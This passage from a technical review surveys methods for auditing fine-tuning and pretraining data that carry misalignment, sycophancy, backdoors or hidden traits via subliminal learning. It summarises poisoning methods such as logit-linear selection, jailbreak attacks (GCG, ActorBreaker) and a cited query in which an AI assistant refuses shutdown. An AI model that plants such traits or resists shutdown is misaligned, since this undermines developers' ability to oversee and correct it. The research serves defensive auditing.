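Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the model's score for evil, and training on only the top 10–20% could make the model more evil than training on the full mixture did. On the code dataset, the model scored about 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture, and about ten times as high after training on the highest-ranked subset. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

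The two approximations also did well on opinions and medical advice, where the flawed answers resemble the harmful behaviour. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, probably because a wrong sum about clips does little to activate an "evil" direction. This is a serious weakness for an audit of value-shaping data, since a content audit is most likely to miss examples that bear little resemblance to the harm they cause. For sycophancy, however, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting what it would have said anyway helped.

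The approximations also have the advantage of needing only the original model. The test texts for Concept Influence and influence functions came from the fine-tuned model's worst answers, so an auditor can use these two methods this way only after the model has been fine-tuned on the data.

The effects were smaller in a test on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its score for evil from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and a score for evil of 0.8. The vector filter did best here, but there was little harm to prevent, because the whole dataset had raised the score for evil by less than two points on a scale of 100.

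### Insecure code and the choice of model

Reddy and colleagues used gradients to tell insecure code from secure code, with an AUC of 0.865 for Mistral but only 0.604 for Qwen. An audit can therefore connect code to harmful behaviour unrelated to code, but the connection can be weak.

When they repeated the comparison with the original models, before training on insecure code, the AUC was 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, both close to chance. A developer who ran this audit before fine-tuning would have learned almost nothing, even with the right harmful answers as a reference.

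Reference answers from one model didn't always work with another either. The misaligned Mistral model separated secure from insecure code almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers (AUC 0.832) as with its own. But the misaligned Qwen model, given Mistral's answers, had an AUC of 0.247. This is worse than chance, since it ranked the secure example as more suspicious in about three out of four pairs.

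### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

The same researchers audited the full Tulu 3 fine-tuning set, which has 939,343 examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, simplifies a gradient compression method called LoRIF by leaving out the curvature correction and running the backward pass through only the last four blocks of the network, which takes a small fraction of the usual time. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, computing the compressed gradients for the whole set took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

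The reference set was 43,469 unsafe answers from a public safety dataset. Reddy and colleagues grouped these into clusters, scored each training example by how well its gradient matched the nearest cluster, and removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples. They trained four models on the remaining data, which they call SafeTulu, and attacked them with GCG, which adds a string of characters to a harmful request and optimizes the string to make the model comply. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

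| Training data | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Without a random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Without the 20% a language-model judge scored least safe | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Without the 20% chosen by the gradient method of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

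The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative: Qwen's attack success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The relative reduction was 20% for the small Llama model and 14% for Olmo. SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rates against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a harmful request through several innocent-looking questions, but those reductions were only 3 to 7 points. Between 30% and 43% of attacks of either kind still succeeded against the small models.

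The models lost little ability. On GSM8K, accuracy went from 33.4% to 32.6% for the small Llama model, from 35.2% to 36.7% for Olmo and from 68.5% to 67.5% for the large Llama model. Qwen's score on following instructions rose from 37.2% to 46.1%, but this probably had nothing to do with the choice of examples, since removing examples at random gave 45.2% and the runs on the full dataset varied widely.

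### Costs of a large removal

Nobody knows how many of the 188,000 removed examples were harmful, and some were probably useful. The filter removed about 40% of two subsets that Tulu 3 includes to teach models how to handle harmful requests. One of the removed examples is a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers and doesn't subtract refusals, so an example may score high just because it shares a topic with an unsafe answer.

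Removing even more data reversed the benefit. For the small Llama model, GCG attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time with the full dataset, 35.0% after removing 5%, 33.7% after 10%, 30.3% after 20%, and 39.0% after 40%. An auditor can't tell the best cut-off from the scores and has to train a model at each of several candidate cut-offs to find it.

The comparison with the content audit is also closer than the table suggests. The judge graded examples from 0 to 5 for unsafe content, with ties broken at random. When the audit removed 20% of Tulu 3, it took between 15.4% and 15.7% of nearly every maths, science and coding subset, as one would expect if almost all of those examples scored 0 and the ones removed were picked at random. In that case, the judge scored only about 5% of Tulu 3 above 0, and most of the 20% was a random selection. The audit's best result for the small Llama model was 35.0%,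 after removing 10%. Gradients reached 33.7% at the same point, a difference well within the uncertainty of the runs. The clear advantage of gradients was in finding more examples to remove once those the judge had scored above 0 were gone.

In one maths subset, the removed examples were 1.7 times as likely to contain a Python error message, and in another the filter tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function. Reddy and colleagues speculate that short, direct tasks teach a model to comply at once, but they didn't test this by removing only such examples and retraining.

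### Preference pairs that taught compliance

After fine-tuning a model on answers, developers often train it on preference pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a fault that arose unintentionally at this stage in an open model, OLMo 2 7B. The model began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as writing false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, though it still refused such requests without the instruction.

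The method resembles the projection difference. For each of 150 harmful requests, the researchers subtracted the activations on the earlier model's refusal from those on the later model's compliant answer. They averaged these differences into one direction. Then, for each of 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the accepted answer, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction.

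Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, with no loss on tests of maths, instruction following or excessive refusal. This was better than a gradient method or a judge that compared the toxicity of the two answers, although both did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Once the direction existed, scoring the data took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient method, and the judge cost about $500.

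Many of the highest-ranked pairs were obviously mislabelled: the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs instead of deleting them cut harmful answers by 78%, but slightly reduced maths performance. The ranking also helped trace the behaviour to some of the twenty language models that had written the answers, and leaving out data from the worst four reduced it by 84%. A reader could easily have confirmed these faults once they were pointed out, so this finding is more practical than a ranking that can be checked only by retraining. The problem may be common, since Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training on two other public preference sets also made models less robust to certain harmful requests.

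### Bad advice of unequal effect

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* tests whether some bad training examples do more harm than others, whereas most research on emergent misalignment treats examples as simply good or bad. It uses sets of about 6,000 wrong answers to questions about cars, careers and education. To build the query, the researchers collected ten answers from the misaligned model to each of 44 questions. They weighted each answer's gradient by how much better or worse the answer was than the average for the same question. Like subtracting the refusals in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, this cancels out whatever good and bad answers share.

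After training on all the career advice, 45% of OLMo 3 7B's answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 training runs. Models trained on a single tenth of the ranked examples were generally more misaligned the higher that tenth ranked, so the scores are informative throughout the ranking. But the less influential examples are also harmful, so deleting the top fifth would still leave a developer with a badly misaligned model.

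WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text, was less useful for distinguishing among bad examples. Removing the ones it rated most harmful made no significant difference. In an equal mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence. Yet removing the top 20% of examples by influence left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the top 20% by WildGuard.

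The most influential examples differed between models. For car advice, the rankings from most pairs of models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, but for careers and education some correlations were negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation between runs explains only part of the disagreement. Removing examples based on another model's scores usually had some effect on OLMo, but less than using OLMo's own scores. These results are a reason for caution about SafeTulu, where one small Qwen model was used to choose the data for all four models, although the filter helped all of them.

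The researchers couldn't say what makes an example influential. A judge model rated each piece of advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the person asking. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by these ratings had less effect than choosing them by influence. An example's length and training loss predicted very little. One of the ten most influential examples tells somebody returning to work to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. This is plainly more absurd than one of the ten least influential, which recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, but absurdity alone doesn't reproduce the ranking.

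Some examples may have had little effect on the model's values partly because they taught it less overall. After training on only the least influential 20%, the model gave bad career advice less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full set.

### Tracing a persona to web pages

If fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona that already exists, an auditor might look for its origin in the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues tried this with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time and some have a recognizable meaning. They worked with four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, in four steps:

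1. Fine-tune one copy of each model on bad advice and another on good advice, and find the features that are more active in the first copy.
2. Add promising features to the activations of the well-behaved copy, to see which ones make it misbehave.
3. Rank a million web pages by how strongly they activate these features, averaged over each page.
4. Fine-tune models on the highest-ranked pages, to see whether the pages cause misalignment.

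The second step produced strong evidence that the features affect the model's behavior. Adding a single feature for a "harmful jailbreak persona" to Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding random features had almost no effect. The pages that activated the important features were often about villains, domination or manipulation, and many came from blogs, opinion pieces and fan sites about fictional characters. Features for sarcasm or for getting round restrictions responded to pages that shared a style or theme but covered many topics.

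Fine-tuning on these pages mostly made the models incoherent. The researchers turned 1,000 of the best matches into questions and answers, keeping the human wording. After fine-tuning on this data, at most 4.6% of a model's answers were misaligned, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini used the same pages only as inspiration for new questions and answers, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. With random pages as inspiration, 4.0% were misaligned. Both the content of the pages and the form or phrasing of the synthetic text therefore contributed to the misalignment.

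This leaves the origin of the personas unproven. The developers haven't published the models' training data, so the million pages came from a similar public corpus. A page can also activate a feature without having helped to create it. The human-written pages failed in fine-tuning, but they could still be the source, because a persona might form slowly over billions of pages in pretraining. Testing this would require pretraining a model without such pages, which Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford.

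### Reference sets and unknown traits

A reference set doesn't have to be large or cover every form of the behaviour. Ten examples about illegal activities were enough for He and colleagues to find data that weakened refusals in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, half of the 44 questions gave almost the same results as all of them, and questions about one kind of harm helped find examples that caused other kinds. Contrast between good and bad answers and the use of answers from a model in which they work as a reference both seem to matter more than quantity.

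But someone still has to name the trait to look for. The audits of bad advice and insecure code began with a model that was already giving harmful answers, and the audit of Tulu 3 looked only for data that resembles unsafe answers. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether their method works for a particular trait such as sycophancy. A dataset that made a model favour one political party could pass all of these audits if nobody had thought to include political bias in the reference set.

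Goodfire took a step towards an untargeted audit. It compared the change in OLMo 2's answers to random user prompts with the accepted and rejected answers in random training pairs, then clustered the similarities. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the later model had stopped refusing. In one, the matching training pairs rewarded compliance, while in the other they rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned. Other clusters reflected harmless changes, such as new formatting and wordier greetings. The researchers don't claim they would have discovered the role of formatting instructions this way.

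Kowal and colleagues tested a similar method on a backdoor. They trained a 33-million-parameter model to write malicious text, such as repeated declarations of hatred, whenever a trigger appeared. They looked for internal features that changed both when they swapped the original model for the backdoored one and when they swapped clean data for poisoned data. By ranking training examples by their influence on these features, they identified the poisoned ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, without using the trigger or the planted behaviour. The auditor needs the original model and data known to be clean, which a developer might have but the buyer of a finished model usually would not.

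## Experiments on data whose text shows no sign of the trait it carries

An expert can see that insecure code and bad medical advice, the usual data in experiments on emergent misalignment, are wrong. Number sequences give a content audit much less evidence. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a preference for owls, or even misaligned behaviour, by training on lists of numbers that another model wrote. They called this subliminal learning.

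The experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. The researchers show it a few numbers, ask for up to ten more, and keep only answers that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune the student on these sequences without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "owl". Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues tried to identify the trait from the sequences alone, for example with a judge model, and failed.

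Researchers mostly study animal preferences because they are easy to measure, but more serious traits can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that a backdoor can transfer, and so can a tendency to hack tasks when the model works as an agent, although the effect depends on the precise set-up. In *Phantom Transfer*, some poisoning of this kind survived every filter that the researchers applied to the data. However, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found subtle traces of the planted preference in that data, which people and judge models could often identify by reading.

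### Why one small step moves the student towards the teacher

According to the summary in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

To see why, suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, which slightly changes the teacher's answers on every subject, including numbers. A training step moves the student roughly along *F*Δ, the direction that best reduces the gap between their answers. The matrix *F* describes how strongly each parameter change affects the answers. Like the Gauss-Newton Hessian, it has no negative curvature, so the dot product Δ · *F*Δ can't be negative and the step can't lead away from the teacher.

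Suppose a model has two parameters, the teacher differs from the student by (0.1, 1), and *F* is 100 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. The step is then proportional to (10, 1). Its dot product with (0.1, 1) is positive (2), so the student moves towards the teacher. But the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.2, because the step mostly changes the first parameter, which matters most for numbers. A student built on a different model is not guaranteed to move towards the teacher, because its parameters do different things.

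In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) found this distortion in real models. Their teacher's trait was a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations, so they could measure how much of it a student recovered. The average gradient pointed only partly towards the vector, however many sequences they used. Further training steps gradually corrected the direction but also amplified the noise from sampling the teacher's answers. A few hundred sequences were enough to recover the vector almost exactly when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, but even tens of thousands were not enough when it learned from ordinary sampled text. An auditor normally has only the sampled text, so any single sequence is likely to be weak evidence.

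The theorem covers a teacher whose parameters have changed, but a teacher with a system prompt has the same parameters as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they replaced the student's activation along that vector with the original model's, the student lost more than half of the acquired behaviour. For four of the 16 animals they tested on a Qwen model, adding the vector directly never made the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire a preference for those animals either.

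### The same data in different training runs

The training method also affects whether a student acquires the trait. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which each weight matrix can change. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a system prompt about loving cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

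When Feng and colleagues increased the data to 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set was much less effective than adding new sequences. The full fine-tuning result counts against the view that the effect depends on adapters, which gives *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) its title.

This is a problem for anyone who checks a dataset by training on it and testing the result. A developer could fully fine-tune a model on the 25,800 sequences, find no preference for cats, and pass the data on to someone who trains a small adapter on it instead.

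### Ordinary preference pairs that carry a trait

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduces logit-linear selection, which picks examples from an existing collection of preference pairs instead of having a teacher model write them. The method scores each pair by how much a system prompt describing the trait increases a model's preference for the accepted answer over the rejected one. The pairs with the highest scores form the new training set.

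Strength here means a difference in log-probabilities. Suppose the accepted answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −41, a difference of 1. With a system prompt about owls, the values become −38 and −40.5, a difference of 2.5. The pair's score is the increase, 1.5, and it can be this high even if neither answer mentions an owl.

A model trained on the selected pairs behaves to some extent as if it had the system prompt. In one case the prompt said to respond in Spanish, and the trained model did so even though the selected pairs contained no Spanish. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by treating each example and each system prompt as a vector, where the dot product of the two approximates the log-probability of the answer. Most examples have a tiny positive or negative correlation with any given trait. These correlations largely cancel in a random collection but add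 up in a selected one. Suppose each of 25,000 selected pairs pulls the model 0.01 units towards the trait, and also 1 unit forwards or backwards at random along an unrelated direction. The total pull is then 250 units towards the trait and typically about 158 units along the unrelated direction.

Number sequences mainly affect students that share the teacher's base model, but these selections also work on other models. In lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) attribute the transfer across models to similarities in how different models represent prompts and answers.

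Preference labels can carry a trait even when a neutral model wrote all the answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a judge model with a system prompt about a favourite animal determined which was labelled preferred and which rejected. Training the neutral model on these labels shifted it towards the judge's animal, and training it on swapped labels shifted it away. The effect varied between animals and was weakest for pandas. The main experiments based the labels on the judge's log-probabilities instead of its written verdicts.

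### Activations and gradients before fine-tuning

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the original model's activations or gradients could expose number sequences before anyone trained on them. They used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. One kind of teacher had a system prompt about an animal, and the other had a steering vector for the animal. They made the cat vector by taking the model's activations on a request to talk about cats and subtracting the average over 55 animals.

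The activations did not reveal the trait. The researchers averaged them over 512 sequences from a steered teacher and subtracted the average over 512 sequences from an unbiased model. The difference did not correlate with the correct animal's vector, and adding it to the model did not produce a coherent preference.

Gradients did better, but only for steered teachers. The average gradient on each dataset tended to match the steering vector of the correct animal, clearly in Gemma and less so in Llama. When the researchers added Gemma's gradient to its activations, the model's preference shifted moderately towards the animal. But the researchers could recognize the match only because they already had a vector for each animal. The words that the gradient promoted most had nothing to do with animals, so an auditor without a list of candidate traits would have learned little. For teachers with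 a system prompt, neither signal revealed anything in either model.

Training also changed the students differently depending on the kind of teacher. When the teacher was steered, the change in a Gemma student's activations mostly promoted forms of the word "cat". When the teacher was prompted, the promoted words were mostly unintelligible, and a steering vector trained on the sequences didn't transfer the preference.

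This conflicts with the finding by Blank and colleagues that students of prompted teachers do learn a steering vector. The studies may disagree partly because they looked for different vectors. Blank and colleagues measured how the system prompt changed the activations, while Hadley and Gultepe used the model's activations when it talks about the animal. The studies also used different models. Gradients on prompted data may therefore still point towards a vector that Hadley and Gultepe didn't check.

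The experiments also provide some evidence that a more careful reading of the text would not have revealed the trait. Adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should weaken meaningful associations that a clever reader could find, such as a link between cats and the number nine from the saying that cats have nine lives. The stronger transfer therefore suggests that much of the signal comes from accidental connections inside the model. The study covered only two fairly small models and about eight animals.

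### Recovering the hidden system prompt

SALVE, a method from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, doesn't require a list of candidate traits. It looks for a system prompt that would explain the dataset. If a teacher with a system prompt wrote the answers, then on average no other prompt makes them more probable than the original one. (The proof assumes that nobody has filtered the answers, which isn't true of most experiments.) An auditor can't try every possible prompt, so SALVE approximates the search:

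1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go, and use gradient descent to find values that make the dataset's answers as probable as possible. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it puts the vectors into words.
3. Build the text up one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, sample 16 continuations of each of the best four drafts, and keep the four that make a batch of 256 training examples most probable.
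4. Return the best draft from any round.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on each of four sets of 10,000 number sequences from a Qwen model, one set each for cats, dogs, eagles and owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". With the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original prompts and 4% with no system prompt. An earlier method that also has the model put optimized vectors into words named the animal in 17 runs. Seven other prompt-search methods never named it and usually produced gibberish or generic instructions.

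SALVE also identified the animal for datasets that had hardly any effect on the students. Two Llama models barely changed after standard training on their own teachers' sequences, but they acquired the preference when the researchers trained only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. An audit of the data can therefore expose a risk that a single training run would not reveal.

The most realistic test used logit-linear selection with a small OLMo model to pick 25,000 of 740,000 ordinary preference pairs that would convey either sycophancy or misalignment. The researchers then ran SALVE three times with each of five models, four of which were not used in the selection. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change behaviour, and a judge checked whether any guess matched the trait. For almost every model, at least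 one of the three prompts usually led to a correct guess. To check that the method did not find a trait in any data it was given, the researchers also ran it on 25,000 random pairs. Those prompts were almost always generic, and correct guesses were very rare.

The recovered prompts still need careful reading. One from the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, along with a remark about carbohydrates. A single prompt may also capture only a dataset's most noticeable effect, and Hu and colleagues tested only data built to carry a trait. In a normal fine-tuning set, the best prompt might describe the format of the answers and leave out a weaker political slant.

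SALVE was much less reliable with steered teachers, naming the animal in 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, it had a draft that named the animal but selected a different draft. The gradient method showed roughly the reverse pattern, working only for steered teachers. An auditor who doesn't know how a teacher acquired its trait would therefore have reason to try both methods.

### Looking for what several datasets share

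Egan and colleagues start from the idea that a teacher with a trait passes it on in everything it writes, while the skills that a student learns vary from task to task. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. For each dataset *j*, it records the update Δⱼ, the difference between the parameters after and before training. It then estimates the direction of the trait as

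*S*⁻¹ Δ̄, scaled to length one,

where Δ̄ is the average update and *S* is the covariance matrix, which describes how the updates vary around that average. In effect, the formula divides the average movement along each direction by its variance, so it favours directions in which every dataset moves the model by a similar amount.

Suppose three datasets move a model by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction, and by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a trait direction. The average update is (6, 1), which is mostly skill. The variance is about 10.7 for the skill and 0.02 for the trait, and the two movements are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.56 for the skill and 50 for the trait, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait.

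Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the trait under three assumptions. Every dataset must transfer the trait in the same direction, and much more consistently than any skill. The strength of the trait must be uncorrelated with any skill across the datasets. The parts of the updates specific to single tasks must average to zero. If the variance divided by the squared average is at most *r* for the trait and at least *R* for every skill, then the share of the estimate's squared length that lies off the trait is at most about (*r*/*R*)². In the example this limit is about 0.5%.

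A Qwen model with a system prompt about an animal produced data for ten tasks, including number sequences, code, maths reasoning, news summaries, and lists of colours, names and minerals. The researchers calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the update for the tenth. At a suitable removal strength, the preference for the animal disappeared and the model did the task as well as before, though they didn't measure performance on code.

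The direction is a list of numbers, so an auditor has to find out what it means. Egan and colleagues subtracted several times the original amount of it, which pushes the model far in the opposite direction. At about five to eight times the original amount, the model mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. This reveals the trait without questions designed to elicit it. The result is somewhat puzzling, because reversing a preference might be expected to produce a dislike or have no effect. Beyond this range, the model's output became incoherent.

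STIFLE always returns a direction, whether or not the teacher has a trait. That direction could be a habit of style that appears in all the teacher's writing, so finding one isn't evidence of tampering until somebody has interpreted it. The tests also suited the method, because the same system prompt was active in every task. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. A trait that appears only with a trigger might affect only some datasets, which would violate the first assumption.

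### Tainted datasets and tainted examples

All these audits need access to a model's parameters, but they differ in what else the auditor has to have.

| Audit | Needs candidate traits | Needs several datasets | Result with prompted teachers | Result with steered teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations | Yes | No, but needs clean sequences to compare | Nothing | Nothing |
| Average gradients | Yes | No | Nothing | A match with the right animal, weaker in Llama |
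| SALVE | No | No | Animal named in 18 of 20 runs | Animal named in 22 of 108 runs |
| STIFLE | No | Yes, from one teacher | Preference removed | Not tested |

None of the methods needs the teacher if the data already exists. An auditor with only one dataset would need the teacher to produce more datasets for STIFLE. A developer who generates training data with its own models probably has both the teacher and the data.

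The results all concern whole datasets. Hadley and Gultepe averaged over hundreds of sequences, SALVE fits one prompt to all the examples, and STIFLE reduces each dataset to a single update. This is enough if one teacher wrote the entire dataset, because the developer can discard it all. When Hu and colleagues diluted the number sequences with unbiased ones, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same proportion of biased sequences at which students began to acquire the preference. The auditor would then know that the mixture contains biased sequences, but not which ones to remove.

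After recovering a prompt, the auditor could then score each example by how much more probable the prompt makes the example's answer. Logit-linear selection uses the same kind of comparison. These experiments don't establish how well such scores would separate tainted examples from clean ones, and every wrong detail in the recovered prompt would add errors.

Logit-linear selection causes the problem through its choice of preference pairs, so there may be no tainted examples to find. Each pair came from an ordinary collection, where other pairs presumably offset its slight pull towards the trait. A developer who has the original collection can go back to it, but one who received only the selected pairs can't restore the balance by deleting a few suspicious ones.

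## Audits at the size of a pretraining corpus

The largest fine-tuning set in these experiments held about a million examples. A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions or billions of documents, which makes it harder for an auditor to compute a signal for every document, store the signals, and act on the resulting ranking. Compression has made storage manageable, and a large developer could afford the computation. Acting on the ranking is harder, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough for an attack, and even a very accurate audit will flag far more clean documents than that.

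### Narrowing the candidates

Grosse and colleagues computed influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The training gradients were too large to store, so they had to recompute them for each new set of queries. To reduce this work, they compared each gradient with dozens of queries before discarding it. They also narrowed the candidates with TF-IDF, a text-search score that counts the words a document shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. They could still search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and they think they probably missed some texts more influential than the ones they found.

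The results also show why a word filter is risky. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query, and one was about bishops in the American colonies. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. A filter based on shared words could easily discard texts like this, which share the query's theme but few of its words. It would also have no basis for linking the file-copying function to the hitman answer.

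Recomputing the gradients soon becomes impractical. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours on an A100 GPU to compare 256 queries with a billion tokens of text for an eight-billion-parameter model. It would have to repeat most of this work for the next 256 queries.

### LoGra's two-sided projection

The alternative is to compute each document's gradient once, compress it and store it. TRAK compresses gradients with a random matrix, but this matrix gets too big for large models. Reducing the gradient of an eight-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would take a 128-terabyte matrix. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, needs only about 1 gigabyte for its matrices because it compresses the factors of the gradient before combining them.

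Like K-FAC, LoGra makes use of the fact that each entry in a token's gradient is an activation entering the layer times a gradient at its output. It handles each weight matrix in four steps:

1. For each token, take the list of activations entering the layer and the list of gradients at its output.
2. Multiply each list by its own fixed random matrix, which shortens it from thousands of numbers to, say, 32.
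3. Multiply every number in one short list by every number in the other, which gives a table of 32 by 32.
4. Add up the tables for all the tokens in the document.

Suppose a layer has two inputs with activations 2 and 1, and two outputs with gradients 3 and 5. The full gradient has entries 6, 10, 3 and 5, which add up to 24. Adding the activations first gives 3, adding the output gradients gives 8, and their product is also 24. LoGra uses random weights instead of plain sums, but the same algebra applies, so it gets the compressed gradient without building the full one.

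Once the gradients were stored, LoGra compared documents with queries about 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC, though it was slightly less accurate in small retraining tests. Choe and colleagues then applied it to a random sample of a billion tokens of web text. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, nearly a thousand times as much as the text, and they say that storage, not computing power, determined the size of the sample.

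### LoRIF's rank-one factors

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compress the gradients a second time. They replace each table with two lists, *u* and *v*, chosen so that multiplying every number in *u* by every number in *v* comes as close as possible to the table. With *u* = (3, 1, 2) and *v* = (2, 1, 0), the products are

6, 3, 0
2, 1, 0
4, 2, 0

so six numbers are enough to store nine. For a 32 by 32 table, the saving is much larger: two lists of 32 make 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The similarity of two documents at this layer is (*u* · *u*′)(*v* · *v*′), so the auditor doesn't have to rebuild the tables to compare them.

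Few real gradients fit this pattern well. In OLMo 3 7B, the two lists captured only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the tables. The method works anyway because the storage it saves can be used for larger tables, which improve the ranking more than storing small tables accurately. On GPT-2, LoRIF had an LDS of 0.207 with 17 gigabytes of stored gradients, while LoGra needed 144 gigabytes to reach 0.214. EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining about twice as well, with an LDS of 0.394, but it took 20 hours to answer the queries, while the other two methods, which can be scaled up, took less than a minute.

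LoRIF answers queries faster than LoGra but does not reduce the initial computation. For 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and OLMo 3 7B, both methods took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU to process the data. LoRIF then scored 1,000 queries in 36 seconds, while LoGra took 782 seconds. Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only on fine-tuning data, and they leave tests on a full pretraining corpus to future work.

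### What a full pass would cost

The table gives rough estimates of the time and storage these methods would need for a corpus of 260 billion tokens. It scales up the measured figures in proportion, assuming 1,000 tokens per document, or 260 million documents in total.

| Method and model | Measured on | Estimated computing | Estimated storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, Llama 3 8B | Speed and storage for 1 billion tokens | 15,400 A100-hours | 910 terabytes |
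| LoRIF, OLMo 3 7B | 2.2 million examples | 8,000 H200-hours | 10 terabytes |
| SimpleLoRIF, Qwen 3 0.6B | 939,343 examples | 2,250 H100-hours | About 2 terabytes |

The last row extrapolates from the run by Reddy and colleagues on Tulu 3, and it holds only if the documents are about as long as the examples in that set. Its storage figure assumes 64 numbers for each of the seven weight matrices in the network's last four blocks. SimpleLoRIF needs few resources partly because its model is small, and a small model's rankings may not match those from the model under audit.

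A large developer could afford any of these amounts. At the cloud prices that Choe and colleagues quote, the LoGra run would cost about $62,000 in computing and another $20,000 a month in storage. But current corpora are much larger than 260 billion tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, for which even SimpleLoRIF would need about 130,000 GPU-hours.

### TrackStar's search of a whole corpus

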